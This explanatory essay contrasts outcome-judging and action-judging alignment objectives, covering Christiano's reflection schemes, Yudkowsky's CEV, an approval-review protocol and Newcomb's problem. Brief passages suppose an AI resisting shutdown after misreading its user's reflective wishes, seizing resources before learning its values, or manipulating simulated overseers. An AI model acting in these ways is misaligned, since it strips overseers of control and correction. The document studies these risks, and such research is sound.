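# Judging outcomes versus judging actions in reflection-based AI objectives

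## What are the two objectives, and who does the judging?

An AI system that acts on its own needs a standard for choosing between actions. Researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make such systems do what people want) call this standard the system's objective. In one family of proposals, the AI should do whatever is best according to the judgement that a person or group, called the reflector, would reach after thinking for a very long time with all the help they could ask for. In an outcome-judging objective, the reflector scores whole worlds, and the AI picks the action whose expected resulting world would score highest. In an action-judging objective, the reflector scores the action itself before the AI takes it.

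Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir above a town, and a storm may arrive overnight. If the AI holds the water back and the storm comes, the river will flood the lower streets. If it releases water this evening and the storm passes to the north, the farms will run short in August. One way to consult the reflector is to describe a complete history, in which the gates opened, the storm missed and the farmers rationed water, and ask how good that world is. Another is to describe the situation this evening and ask how good it would be to open the gates. The reflector can answer the first question without knowing anything about weather, but answering the second requires a view on how likely the storm is.

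### Why define an objective through reflection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the two objectives as a pair in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* (Arbital was a reference site that carried posts from his blog). He thinks a utility function, which gives every possible world a number (higher for better), could probably describe his preferences. But he doubts that his own has any simple statement, and if it has one he certainly doesn't know it. So he specifies a way of finding the number, rather than writing down what is good for the AI to pursue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, which means describing what is good by describing how to tell what is good. The EA Forum entry *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with direct specification, and gives as its example a definition in terms of what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

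Another weakness of a direct list is that it freezes the opinions of whoever wrote it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which describes a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence and asking it for glorious deaths in battle. A modern list would be kinder, but it would still freeze its writers' opinions. The philosopher William Frankena's catalogue of things good in themselves has more than 25 items and is surely incomplete. The Greeks could more usefully have asked the superintelligence what they would want if they learned more facts, heard more arguments and understood themselves better.

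People who disagree about the answer may also be able to agree on the question. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each object to an AI with the other's figure built in, and neither would be happy with the average, but both might accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence. Yudkowsky hopes that people who disagree about values can agree in the same way, though such agreement is easier before anyone has seen the AI's output.

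### What the reflector is given, and who the reflector is

A simple example of an "idealised" person on Arbital is a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so you bring lemonade, because your friend would have asked for it had they known what you know. You have idealised your friend by adding one fact. Yudkowsky's full version adds knowledge, including knowledge of expected outcomes, time to consider arguments and judge whether they hold, and self-knowledge. With self-knowledge, someone who campaigns against green shoes out of supposed goodness of heart could see how much of the motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them. The best-known phrasing, quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins "if we knew more, thought faster".

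In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano lets the reflector have powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of time and the benefit of hindsight. He also sees a danger in giving the reflector too much. A person who thinks for an enormously long time, or who discovers that they are a character in a thought experiment, may end up with different priorities. They may care less about the real world or decide that they are living in a simulation. He is therefore interested in much more modest versions, such as what someone would say after a few hours at their own desk under normal conditions. A person who reflects this briefly stays recognisable and is easier to predict, but will miss anything that takes longer than a few hours to work out.

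In Christiano's definitions, the reflector is "I". Yudkowsky's reflector is all of present humanity, and the AI acts only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everyone would presumably still object to being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice to them. A version of the idea also appears in the January 2026 document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its deployed Claude models to have. Anthropic hopes Claude will be good according to the true universal ethics, if one exists. If not, the standard is a consensus that would grow out of humanity's moral traditions. If there is no such consensus either, the standard is the document's own ideals, refined through reflection that people committed to those ideals would endorse. The passage ties goodness to reflection but doesn't choose between scoring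 worlds and scoring acts.

In most of these schemes, nobody actually reflects. The AI predicts what the reflector would conclude after long deliberation, just as you predicted your friend's answer about the lemonade instead of calling to ask. This makes the scheme practical, because a hypothetical person can spend a year on each of a million decisions. But it also makes the scheme depend on the AI's model of the reflector. If the AI is unsure what the reflector would decide, it has to allow for several possible verdicts, and if it is confidently wrong, there is no actual reflector to object.

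### The two definitions

Christiano writes the outcome-judging objective as a function on worlds:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, once I had gone through an idealised process of reflection.

The AI picks the action *a* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(w) \mid do(a)\,]$$

The E stands for expectation, an average in which each possible result counts in proportion to its probability, and "do(a)" means "supposing that the AI does *a*". For the reservoir, imagine that the reflector would score the four possible worlds out of 100 like this:

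| | Storm comes | Storm misses |
|---|---|---|
| Release water tonight | 90 | 60 |
| Hold it back | 10 | 100 |

If the AI puts the chance of a storm at 40 percent, releasing has an expected score of 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72 and holding has an expected score of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 64. The AI therefore opens the gates, even though it sees a 60 percent chance that holding would turn out better. With these scores, releasing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of a storm is above one in three.

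*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) had already attempted a fully formal definition of this general kind. It offered what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to a terrible outcome. The later essay's argument depends on what the formula above leaves out. The formula specifies neither the probabilities over worlds nor the meaning of "do(a)". The second omission matters if, for example, an identical copy of the AI, given the same forecast, runs another dam further down the valley. Opening the gates at one dam does not cause the gates at the other to open, but both copies will make the same decision. Decision theorists disagree about whether the AI should count the second dam's water among the results of its own choice.

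Christiano would like to leave all of that to the AI and the reflector, so he changes what the reflector scores:

U'(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after that same reflection.

The AI now picks the action with the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U'(a)\,]$$

The formula no longer includes worlds or the troublesome "do". The reflector settles on a decision theory and a set of beliefs while reflecting, along with everything else. Until then, the AI averages over what the reflector might conclude. If it can't tell how the reflector would treat the second dam, it gives some weight to each possibility.

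Christiano admits on Arbital that this "feels like a bit of a cheat", but he thinks the feeling is an illusion. Whichever definition the designers choose, they still face the engineering problem of making a capable AI that can reason about what its actions lead to. But they don't have to commit in advance to one philosophical account of that reasoning. Such a commitment could be harmful, because an AI with a bad decision theory or sufficiently bad starting beliefs may have no way to correct them on its own.

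His second reason for preferring U' is that worlds are vast and complicated, and evaluating one properly might require so much thought that the evaluator would become a very different person. Actions, in his phrase, are "close to home". This argument is convincing for opening a sluice gate, but less convincing for an action like releasing a new technology, which takes one line to describe but which nobody could rate sensibly without thinking about a large part of the resulting world.

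Computing the expectation of U' seems to Christiano no harder than computing the expectation of U, and he has only one serious reservation. A superintelligent system probably won't score every possible action and take the best one, because it will have to decide what to think about, among other things. Maximising the value of the resulting world might be a very useful principle for organising the parts of such a system, and he does not know whether maximising U' could serve the same purpose. Christiano later developed the idea into approval-directed agents, which take the action that they expect an overseer would rate highest after long consideration. The idea still has defenders, including Steven Byrnes (2026), who tries to separate it from Christiano's training methods in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*.

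### Predicting and valuing

Good decisions draw on two abilities that are easy to run together. One is foresight, the ability to predict what an action will lead to. The other is the ability to say how good a described world is. An outcome-judging objective keeps them apart: the AI forecasts the worlds, and the reflector supplies only the values. An action-judging objective puts both into a single verdict. If the reflector rates actions by their consequences, the verdict is itself an average, roughly

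$$U'(a) \approx \sum_w P_R(w \mid a)\,U(w)$$

where $P_R$ stands for the probabilities that the reflector would hold at the end of reflection.

The subscript determines whose forecast counts, which can change the AI's choice even when nobody's values change. If the four scores in the table stay the same and the reflector, after reflection, would put the chance of a storm at 20 percent, the reflector rates releasing at 66 and holding at 82. An AI that puts the chance at 40 percent, and knows what the reflector would say, opens the gates under the outcome-judging objective and keeps them shut under the action-judging one.

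Some ways of idealising the reflector close this gap. If the reflector knows everything the AI knows, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, it has the AI's evidence about the storm and should reach a similar forecast. Hindsight also closes the gap, though a reflector with hindsight is no longer strictly judging beforehand. That reflector would know whether the storm came, but the AI does not know this evening, so it must predict the rating by averaging over the weather using its own 40 percent estimate, which again gives 72 and 64. A few hours at a desk would give the reflector neither the AI's evidence nor hindsight. Christiano accepts that U' requires reflection powerful enough to understand the consequences of each action, and considers this extra requirement small.

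Valuing outcomes is also hard. An overseer who evaluates outcomes directly must be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Christiano calls this "probably impractical overkill" for the systems people will build in the near future.

### Wanting an action and wanting a result

Judging actions need not mean judging short-sightedly. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, where Christiano groups together several designs that serve their users' short-term preferences, he describes a player choosing a move in chess. The player may have preferences about the move (castling looks best), what it leads to (keeping the bishop), the game (winning it), what winning brings (respect for the research team) and living a fulfilling life. These preferences differ in how far into the future they extend. That is separate from how much thought the player has given each one, since anyone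 can form a snap opinion about a whole life or spend a month considering one move.

A short-term preference on reflection is what a person would want to happen next if they had a long time to think about it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is a fair analogy. When it plays chess, a neural network quickly suggests a promising move, and a search examines many continuations before the system plays. Both are used to choose the next move. With unlimited search, each move's rating would become the true probability of winning after playing it, so judging a single move can account for the rest of the game.

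The same is true outside the board game. Someone who enjoys sweets but avoids them for their health does not, on reflection, have a short-term preference for sweets, because the later effects already count in how they rank what to eat now. At the reservoir, the reflector who approves of opening the gates may be thinking of August's harvest, or of the state of the valley in fifty years. An action-judging AI acts on the reflector's approval of tonight's release. It does not adopt the fifty-year goal and look for its own way to reach it, so it has no licence to use means the reflector would have rejected. Christiano suspects that this is where the safety of such designs comes from, but he says he can't yet identify the important difference. Preferences about a move differ from preferences about a life in many ways, including how easily an AI could learn them and how much harm a slight error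 would do.

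## How does an objective work when the reflector judges whole worlds?

Christiano worked out an outcome-judging objective in detail in the 2012 post *A formalization of indirect normativity*, which he summarized for LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation*. The basic idea is to put an emulation of a human being, meaning a program that behaves as that person's brain would, in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and to adopt whatever values it eventually decides on. Christiano granted that more philosophical insight might be desirable before anyone attempted such a definition. But he thought that humanity was under threat of catastrophe, and that it made sense to concentrate on survival and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule". He did not recommend building an AI with these values. Because his proposal was precise, people were able to object to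 particular steps.

### Building the reflector

The definition has two parts. H is a mathematical description of one person's brain, and T is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory that H can use.

The designers can define H without understanding the brain. They record a real person in great detail, for instance with brain scans, and define H as the simplest model that fits the recorded inputs and outputs. They require the simplest model because many programs would fit, including one that just plays back the recording and would produce nothing sensible in a situation the recording doesn't cover. A short program that reproduces a lot of varied behaviour probably has to work roughly as the person does, so it should keep behaving like them in new situations.

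You might worry that minds are too delicate for this, since a slightly wrong copy of a brain could behave very strangely. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a discussion that takes its title from a nickname for the proposal, Christiano argues that this delicacy helps. If small errors in the model produce wildly wrong behaviour, then observations of the real person will quickly rule the bad models out. (Bostrom calls the boxed-up person the "crypt", which Christiano concedes is not very flattering.)

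T is easier to specify, because it is just mathematics. A formal description of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory would be enough. Christiano expects the person to use T first to build an extremely pleasant place to work, and then to find company in the form of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The whole community would then work on what should be done.

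The person might accidentally start a program that never finishes, which would hang the terminal forever. A cut-off after, say, a million years of running time would stop such programs. But Christiano wants the person to be able to run calculations of any length eventually, and no rule can distinguish every long calculation from every endless one. So at some point the person has to work without a cut-off.

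### A single number

In Christiano's own version, the process ends by outputting a number, probably only one, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. Other accounts, such as *Superintelligence 21* (a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*), often describe the output as a value function, a rule for scoring any world.

An AI can influence the result of a fixed calculation because the people inside T are free to simulate the actual Earth, including the AI and everything it does there, and to base the number on what they find. If the AI floods the town, the number comes out low. They can also watch the AI reasoning about them. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* compared this to a trade between the AI, which has power over our world but cares only about the number, and the people in T, who control the number and care about our world. Whether the AI could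 use this connection to manipulate them is a separate problem.

Christiano hoped that a number alone would give the people in T detailed control. They could, for example, reward the AI for replacing itself with a completely different kind of agent, so the designers' early mistakes need not be permanent. Another commenter pointed out that to find Earth by brute force, the people in T would have to simulate enormous numbers of worlds, some of them hellish, which a decent person might refuse to do.

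Whether the people in T return a value function or a number, the score is for a complete history. The AI supplies the histories if they return a value function, and they compute the history themselves if they return a number. In both cases, the AI does the forecasting and planning in our world. It can use a strategy that the reflector would never have thought of, as long as the reflector would recognise the result as good. This is the main attraction of judging outcomes, because the reflector's ignorance of hydrology doesn't limit how well the AI can run the reservoir.

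### Acting before anyone knows the answer

Since no real computer could run T, the AI can only predict what the process would output. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay about Bostrom's book, compares the objective's definition to a statement like "let n be the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". Nobody could count those primes, but the number is well defined and mathematicians can estimate it. In Christiano's example, the AI can't predict exactly what the people in T would conclude, but if it can reason as well as we can, it can infer that they would almost certainly give torture a low score.

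*Superintelligence 21* outlines how an AI can act sensibly on such partial knowledge. The AI assigns probabilities to possible worlds, and within each world it assigns probabilities to different accounts of the correct values. It then picks the action with the highest expected value:

$$\text{value of } a = \sum_w P(w \mid a) \sum_u P(u \mid w)\,u(w)$$

Here each *u* is one value function the reflector might settle on. At the reservoir, releasing the water had an expected score of 72 and holding it had 64. Suppose opening the gates would wash away a colony of nesting terns, and the AI estimates a 30 percent chance that the reflector would take 40 points off any world where that happened. The expected score for releasing drops to 72 − 0.3 × 40 = 60, which is below 64, so the AI keeps the gates shut.

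The AI would do better to find out whether the terns matter, though. It could then release the water and score 72 if they don't, or hold the water and score 64 if they do. The expected score is 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 64 = 69.6, so finding out is worth up to 5.6 points. An AI with this kind of goal therefore has a reason to learn more about its own values.

It is less clear whether a real AI could learn anything useful about U. One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* tested the torture argument with a cryptographic hash, a string computed from data that nobody can in practice use to recover the original. Suppose the designers replaced the brain recording in the definition with its hash and an instruction to search all possible recordings for the one that matches. U would be mathematically unchanged, and we would still say that torture is bad under U. But an AI that had only this definition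 and could not break the hash would have no idea whose brain it described or what that person cared about. So the AI might not be able to tell how U ranks torture, even though we can. The commenter suspected that raw brain scans would be almost as unreadable to an AI with realistic computing power.

Christiano answered that the AI could notice how well humans predict one another, and borrow their methods or ask them. The commenter wondered what it would ask, given that we can't formally define torture either. The objection seems strongest against an AI that starts from little besides mathematics. An AI that already knew from human writing what torture is and how people feel about it would have a good basis for guessing H's judgment, provided it understood that H is one of those people.

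Other commenters worried that an AI that needed huge amounts of computation to work out its values might take over the available resources first, and discover only later that it had destroyed something valuable. One coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for such a system. Another commenter replied that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world could probably also see that it should do so without wrecking it. This commenter was more concerned that the AI would not be able to do anything at all with the computing power likely to be available at the start.

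### Valuing an entire future

A reflector who doesn't have to predict or plan still has to understand the world being judged. The four histories at the reservoir involve only floods, crops and rationing, at least for the first few years. A history that runs for a million years could contain sciences and pleasures that nobody has a word for yet, and minds quite unlike ours. To judge how good that world is, the reflector would need to learn its inhabitants' concepts and decide whether their lives go well.

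One commenter on Christiano's summary asked whether U would become obsolete as humans changed themselves, since H describes a brain from today. Christiano replied that H only starts the process. The people in T may eventually run many exotic simulations, including some of the kinds of minds that humans turn into. That would give them access to those minds, which no philosopher has now. But if such a mind reported that its life was wonderful, they would still have to decide how much weight to give the report.

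When Christiano later objected on Arbital that such an overseer must be able to evaluate the whole future of the universe, part of his complaint was that the designers have to define an extremely intelligent overseer before the AI can start work. He preferred schemes in which a simple overseer and a simple agent could grow more capable together. Having to evaluate the whole future looks absurd for an AI that runs one reservoir, but in practice its choices tonight would mostly affect the next few seasons, and rough guesses about the remaining million years would often cancel out. They would not cancel out for an AI whose choices shaped the long-run future, which is the case the 2012 design was meant for.

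The reflector can also be fooled. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* took its central idea from Christiano's proposal. A siren world is a terrible future that passes whatever tests the reflectors use to recognise a good one. An unrestricted search through all possible futures would eventually find some, even if no malicious AI designed them, and anyone who took the time to inspect them would be drawn in. The danger grows as the search widens, because the highest score may result from a scoring error. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* reaches a similar conclusion through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The best world according to an almost correct utility function can be very different from the best world according to the correct one.

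### What long reflection does to the reflector

More time for reflection might expose some of these mistakes, but it also gives the reflector more opportunity to change. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* imagined kidnapping someone and making them spend the rest of their life on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or might give the wrong answer out of spite.

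Christiano thought the comparison was unfair because the person in T has unlimited computing power and can make a comfortable life with plenty of company. That deals with the loneliness but not with the effects of complete control over one's surroundings, which the same commenter compared to taking an untested psychedelic drug. Small early choices could lead to very different conclusions, and someone who can have any pleasure on demand may put off the moral question indefinitely. Another commenter doubted that one person could organise a society of emulated people while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting.

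The person in T would also soon discover that they are in a thought experiment, because their computers would seem infinite. Christiano expected this discovery to change his own views about the moral importance of people in hypotheticals. If human values also have a large selfish component, as another commenter suggested they might, the people in T could tell the AI to serve them instead of the biological humans outside. On Arbital, Christiano later called changing priorities "a particularly severe problem" for the 2012 design, because its process of reflection is so outlandish. His 2021 delegation scheme relies instead on people who live in the real world.

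Reflection is supposed to change the reflector somewhat, but it is hard to tell an improvement from a corruption when the design defines the right values as whatever comes out at the end. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists choices that could decide the result: whose brain to model, at what age, in what environment and for how long. It is even unclear whether H should ever get hungry. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but knowing what hunger feels like may be part of why people care about those who suffer from it. The essay objects that the proposal replaces the question of what is right, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has useful intuitions.

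The essay allows that the model's moral views might eventually settle, in which case the exact running time would stop mattering. If very different people in very different surroundings all settled on the same views, most of the other choices would stop mattering too, but nobody has shown that such people would agree.

### Extrapolating humanity

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) was an earlier proposal of this kind, on the boundary between judging outcomes and judging actions. It describes people as they would be if they had more knowledge, more time to think and the character they wish they had, and if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky included the last condition because other people are part of what makes us kinder, and he did not want to know what each person would become alone in a padded cell. Christiano's H, by contrast, begins alone and has to create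 any companions it has.

The two proposals also differ in the question to be answered. Yudkowsky wanted the first version of the process to be good enough to answer "What should the code of a Friendly AI look like?", or, more generally, to write code that humanity would want to run. The extrapolated people are therefore choosing which program to start next, and they might decide on something other than an AI. This resembles judging an action, but they would know far more than people do now, including where each program would lead, so they could choose by comparing the resulting worlds. Yudkowsky admitted that when he first wrote the essay, he confused this starting procedure with a description of a nice place to live.

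He was also more cautious about distant reflection. He calls a conclusion "short distance" if you would readily agree once someone explained it, and "long distance" if your present self would find it incomprehensible. If there were an 80 percent chance that our very distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand, Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. It should be much easier for very distant selves to forbid things than to order them. A plain expected score has no such asymmetry, so an AI that maximised one would start making cheesecakes.

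When humanity's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky's young AI also leaves the problem pending rather than guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. An AI that averages over possible verdicts would carry on with its best estimate. But later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reconsidered the rules on how much agreement each kind of action requires. He worried that they would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better, and he no longer wanted them in the starting design unless they could avoid that problem.

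Yudkowsky's proposal also includes the idea of a last judge, a person who could look at the outcome before it took effect and veto it, but not rewrite it. Unlike the extrapolated people, the last judge would be an ordinary human with ordinary knowledge, and would have to judge an entire future. They could stop a plan to cover the solar system in paperclips, but they would probably fail to veto a siren world, and they might veto a good future because it looked strange. Yudkowsky expects that some practice we now consider harmless, possibly even sending children to school, will one day horrify us as slavery does. A last judge who still thought the practice harmless might be alarmed by a world that had abolished it.

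## How does an objective work when the reflector must approve each action?

Christiano proposes having the judge evaluate individual actions instead of a whole future. In the approval-directed design he describes on Arbital, an AI called Arthur works for an overseer called Hugh. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action it expects to bring about some result.

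At the reservoir, Arthur's list this evening might have four options: open the gates fully, open them halfway, keep them shut, or telephone the duty engineer. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each one from 0 to 1, and if the phone call scores highest, Arthur makes the call. Hugh never sees the list and may be asleep. Arthur has no instruction to keep the town dry. The town affects its choice only because Hugh would think about the town when rating the options. The quality of the decisions is therefore limited by whichever is weaker, Arthur's predictions or Hugh's judgment.

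### Telling Arthur what approval means

To program this objective, the designers need to define "the rating Hugh would give" in a form the AI can use. Christiano considers three cases, which differ in what the AI understands.

The easiest case is an AI that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The designers write a question: "If Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good this action is, from 0 to 1, what would he answer?" The program evaluates the question once for each action. To get a stronger overseer, the designers edit the question, perhaps replacing Hugh with a panel of hydrologists or "a few hours" with "a month". This AI was hypothetical when Christiano described it in 2014. Today's language models can answer such a question, but a fluent answer may still be a poor prediction of what Hugh would say.

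The opposite extreme is an AI that can only assign probabilities to exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The designers would have to write Hugh and his hours of thought as an algorithm, as Christiano tried to do in 2012. Christiano is hesitant about such definitions, but he finds it promising that the problem is approachable at all in such an extreme case. He expects real systems to fall in between, sharing some but not all of our concepts.

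The designers could also leave "approval" undefined and let Arthur learn what it means from examples. At each time step, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval and records what its sensors show. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any step, including actions that Arthur didn't take. Arthur gradually learns that "approval" means whatever Hugh will enter later, if he enters anything. But Hugh's later behaviour depends on what Arthur does now, so Arthur has to predict its own choices to predict its ratings. Christiano is less comfortable with this version and would not want to use it when the stakes are high.

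Learning from examples is ordinary for small decisions. Christiano had recently written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. The program could then have used the model to decide whether to use A, use B or ask him for more labels.

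### A version people could build

Christiano's later essay *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns learning from examples into a procedure that he says people could program immediately, though he did not expect it to work very well with the technology of the time. It uses two learning algorithms, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. About 99 times in 100, the system simply takes it.
2. The rest of the time, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
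3. If B challenges, a human operator reviews the proposal with the help of AI assistants. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal and gives B +1 or −1 for the challenge.
4. The system then asks A for a new action.

B gains from a challenge only if the operator is more likely than not to agree with B. A learns only from the proposals the operator scores, so it learns to choose as if the operator would review everything. This lets the operator govern a very large number of actions with a small number of real reviews.

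In this version, people actually have to do the reflecting. Christiano argues in *Abstract approval-direction* that they can, because judging an action takes much less reflection than judging a world. Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. With enough reflection, people could find out which box holds it, but to train the AI they only need to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given what the AI knows. But the reflection might last only a week or so, and Christiano considers it a big open question whether that would leave people well enough informed.

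The operator also needs to understand why the AI proposes what it does. In Christiano's example of an AI that flies a drone, it is much easier to train the AI on whether the drone flies well than to build one that can explain why a particular twitch of a motor was the right response to a gust. The scheme depends on AI systems being nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them, even if the explanations take longer.

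### How Hugh should rate

Arthur's behaviour also depends on how Hugh uses the scale. Hugh should give higher ratings to actions that he expects to have better consequences. In simple cases, he could give the best action 1 and everything else 0. If Arthur could predict Hugh's answers exactly, those two ratings would be enough, and Arthur would in effect be following Hugh's instructions. The scale includes the numbers between 0 and 1 because Arthur is usually unsure how Hugh would answer.

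Christiano illustrates the problem with a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the bridge will collapse if it drives across, and it also thinks Hugh knows whether this will happen. Arthur could take a detour instead. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and the other 0, then driving across gets a 1 if the bridge will hold, and the detour gets a 1 if it won't. Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for the detour, so it drives across. Under this rule Arthur takes whichever action is most likely to be best, however terrible the result would be if it isn't.

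Now suppose Hugh's ratings reflect how good each outcome would be. He rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and the detour 0.995.

| Rating rule | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best action scores | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings reflect the stakes | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

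Arthur now chooses the detour. Hugh treats a collapse as 200 times as bad as the delay, so Arthur will cross only if it thinks the chance of a collapse is below 1 in 200.

The same thing happens at the reservoir. Arthur thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the storm will miss, in which case holding the water is best. Under the first rule, holding would therefore get an expected rating of 0.6 and releasing would get 0.4. Arthur would keep the gates shut, even though releasing has the higher expected score when the ratings reflect how bad a flood would be.

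Hugh could also solve the bridge problem by rating the decision based on what Arthur knew at the time. Driving across would then get a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Arthur doesn't know this, so it expects a low rating for driving even if the bridge holds. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies.

The second remedy requires Hugh to know what Arthur was thinking. He might get enough time and resources to study Arthur's reasoning, or several hypothetical Hughs might pass notes to one another as that reasoning develops. Hugh could also approve only of changes to Arthur's thinking that people can still follow.

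Christiano also suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes insist that Arthur consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur can't easily distinguish being right about Hugh from being confidently wrong. If it asks only when it is unsure, it won't ask when it is confidently wrong. A rule like "always telephone before opening the gates fully" makes Arthur ask whether or not it is unsure, though some of the calls will be unnecessary.

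Arthur may be bad at predicting Hugh. Christiano doubts this would be a serious problem, because even a fairly weak AI could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him. An AI that couldn't learn such things would probably be bad at acting in the world generally.

### Making Hugh stronger

Even if Arthur does only what Hugh would approve of, Hugh has reasons to leave the decisions to him. One is that the real Hugh doesn't have to do anything. He can oversee many Arthurs at once while he relaxes, which is often the whole point of automation. The hypothetical Hugh also has plenty of time, computers and assistants.

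Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions than a person normally would. For example, he might rate a chess program's choice of which line of play to examine next, rather than its final move. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions each second, and Hugh hypothetically thinks hard about each one, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

Byrnes, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, asks how a real system would get all these ratings. He points out that even one person on an ordinary day considers several plans per second, or millions a year. AI systems doing a useful amount of work would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. Nobody could hire enough people for that, and the plans would involve concepts that people can't read anyway. So the AI needs a learned substitute for Hugh, and the quality of that substitute limits how well the design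 can work.

Another way to strengthen Hugh is bootstrapping, in which each AI helps to oversee the next. Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, help him with the ratings, or take over as overseer of a more powerful successor. Christiano says this only requires the early overseers to approve of handing over to stronger ones and to be able to recognise an improvement. He prefers many small steps to one large one because small changes are easier to predict and each new AI can help with the next step.

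In the version with A and B, the operator's assistants are also approval-directed agents. They follow almost the same procedure, except that B can challenge everything they propose. Christiano hopes their help would let the operator judge a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. Nobody outside can tell her whether she judged correctly, because the scheme is meant for tasks with no simple test of success. A mistake at one step could therefore affect every later step. When Christiano wrote the essay, he knew of no research on this kind of bootstrapping. Byrnes has always doubted that the training methods Christiano later built around it would work very well.

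### Leaving questions open

Many of the advantages Christiano claims for the design come from how little its designers must decide in advance. A goal-directed AI given the wrong goal may never correct the mistake, because changing its goal would make it less likely to achieve the one it has. Its designers may also lock in its decision theory, its starting beliefs, and even something as obscure as a strange attitude to infinite quantities. An approval-directed agent in a situation nobody planned for does whatever the overseer would most approve of, so nobody has to decide what it should do until the situation arises.

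*Abstract approval-direction* adds some less obvious examples. The designers don't need to assume that a single number can represent a person's values. They also don't need a theory of how an AI should think about itself as a physical object. The overseer would object to any action that damaged the AI's machinery, and Arthur can learn this without doing philosophy. If the best current theory of rational choice recommended something repugnant, the overseer would advise against it, and Arthur would follow that advice rather than the theory.

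Arthur can also repair itself. If Hugh would approve, it can change how it reasons or makes decisions, and even replace Hugh with a better overseer. Christiano calls this a feature because he expects Hugh's values to last even if the overseer changes. However, the design is only as stable as Hugh's judgement, since Arthur will turn itself into a goal-directed agent if Hugh would approve of that.

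Christiano thinks the approach also makes it fairly easy to get an AI to accept correction. Suppose someone firmly tells an AI to switch off, but the AI believes it could serve its users better by continuing. An approval-directed agent switches off if the user would rate that option higher. The user might make exceptions for emergencies, but would take into account how much the AI really knew.

Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019), which collects misunderstandings of Christiano's work, notes that the standard is what people would want on reflection, not what they say now. An AI might correctly learn that its user currently wants to be able to switch it off, wrongly infer that the user would feel differently after more thought, and resist. On reflection, people might also not want to be able to correct the AI, though Dai supposes they would then want something even better.

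### When Hugh has to give his rating

Christiano's claim that the overseer can settle questions of decision theory holds only under certain conditions. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studied an overseer who rates an agent by estimating how much value its action achieves. Both the agent and the overseer then use a decision theory, and Oesterheld worked out whose theory determines what the agent does.

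The disagreement shows up in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 90 percent of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box. Otherwise, the closed box is empty. Evidential decision theorists treat your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. For them, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theorists answer that your choice can't change what is in the closed box, so you always get $1,000 more by taking both.

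Suppose Hugh accepts the evidential theory and Arthur uses the causal one. If Hugh sees only which boxes Arthur took, he gives a rating of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. Arthur's choice causes the rating, so Arthur should take one box even by its own theory. But if Hugh waits to see the money and rates Arthur by the amount, Arthur reasons that it can't change what is in the closed box, and takes both. Oesterheld proves that the pattern holds for every combination of the two theories. The agent's choice follows the overseer's decision theory if the overseer judges only the action, and the agent's own theory if the overseer has seen enough of the result that the action gives them no further information.

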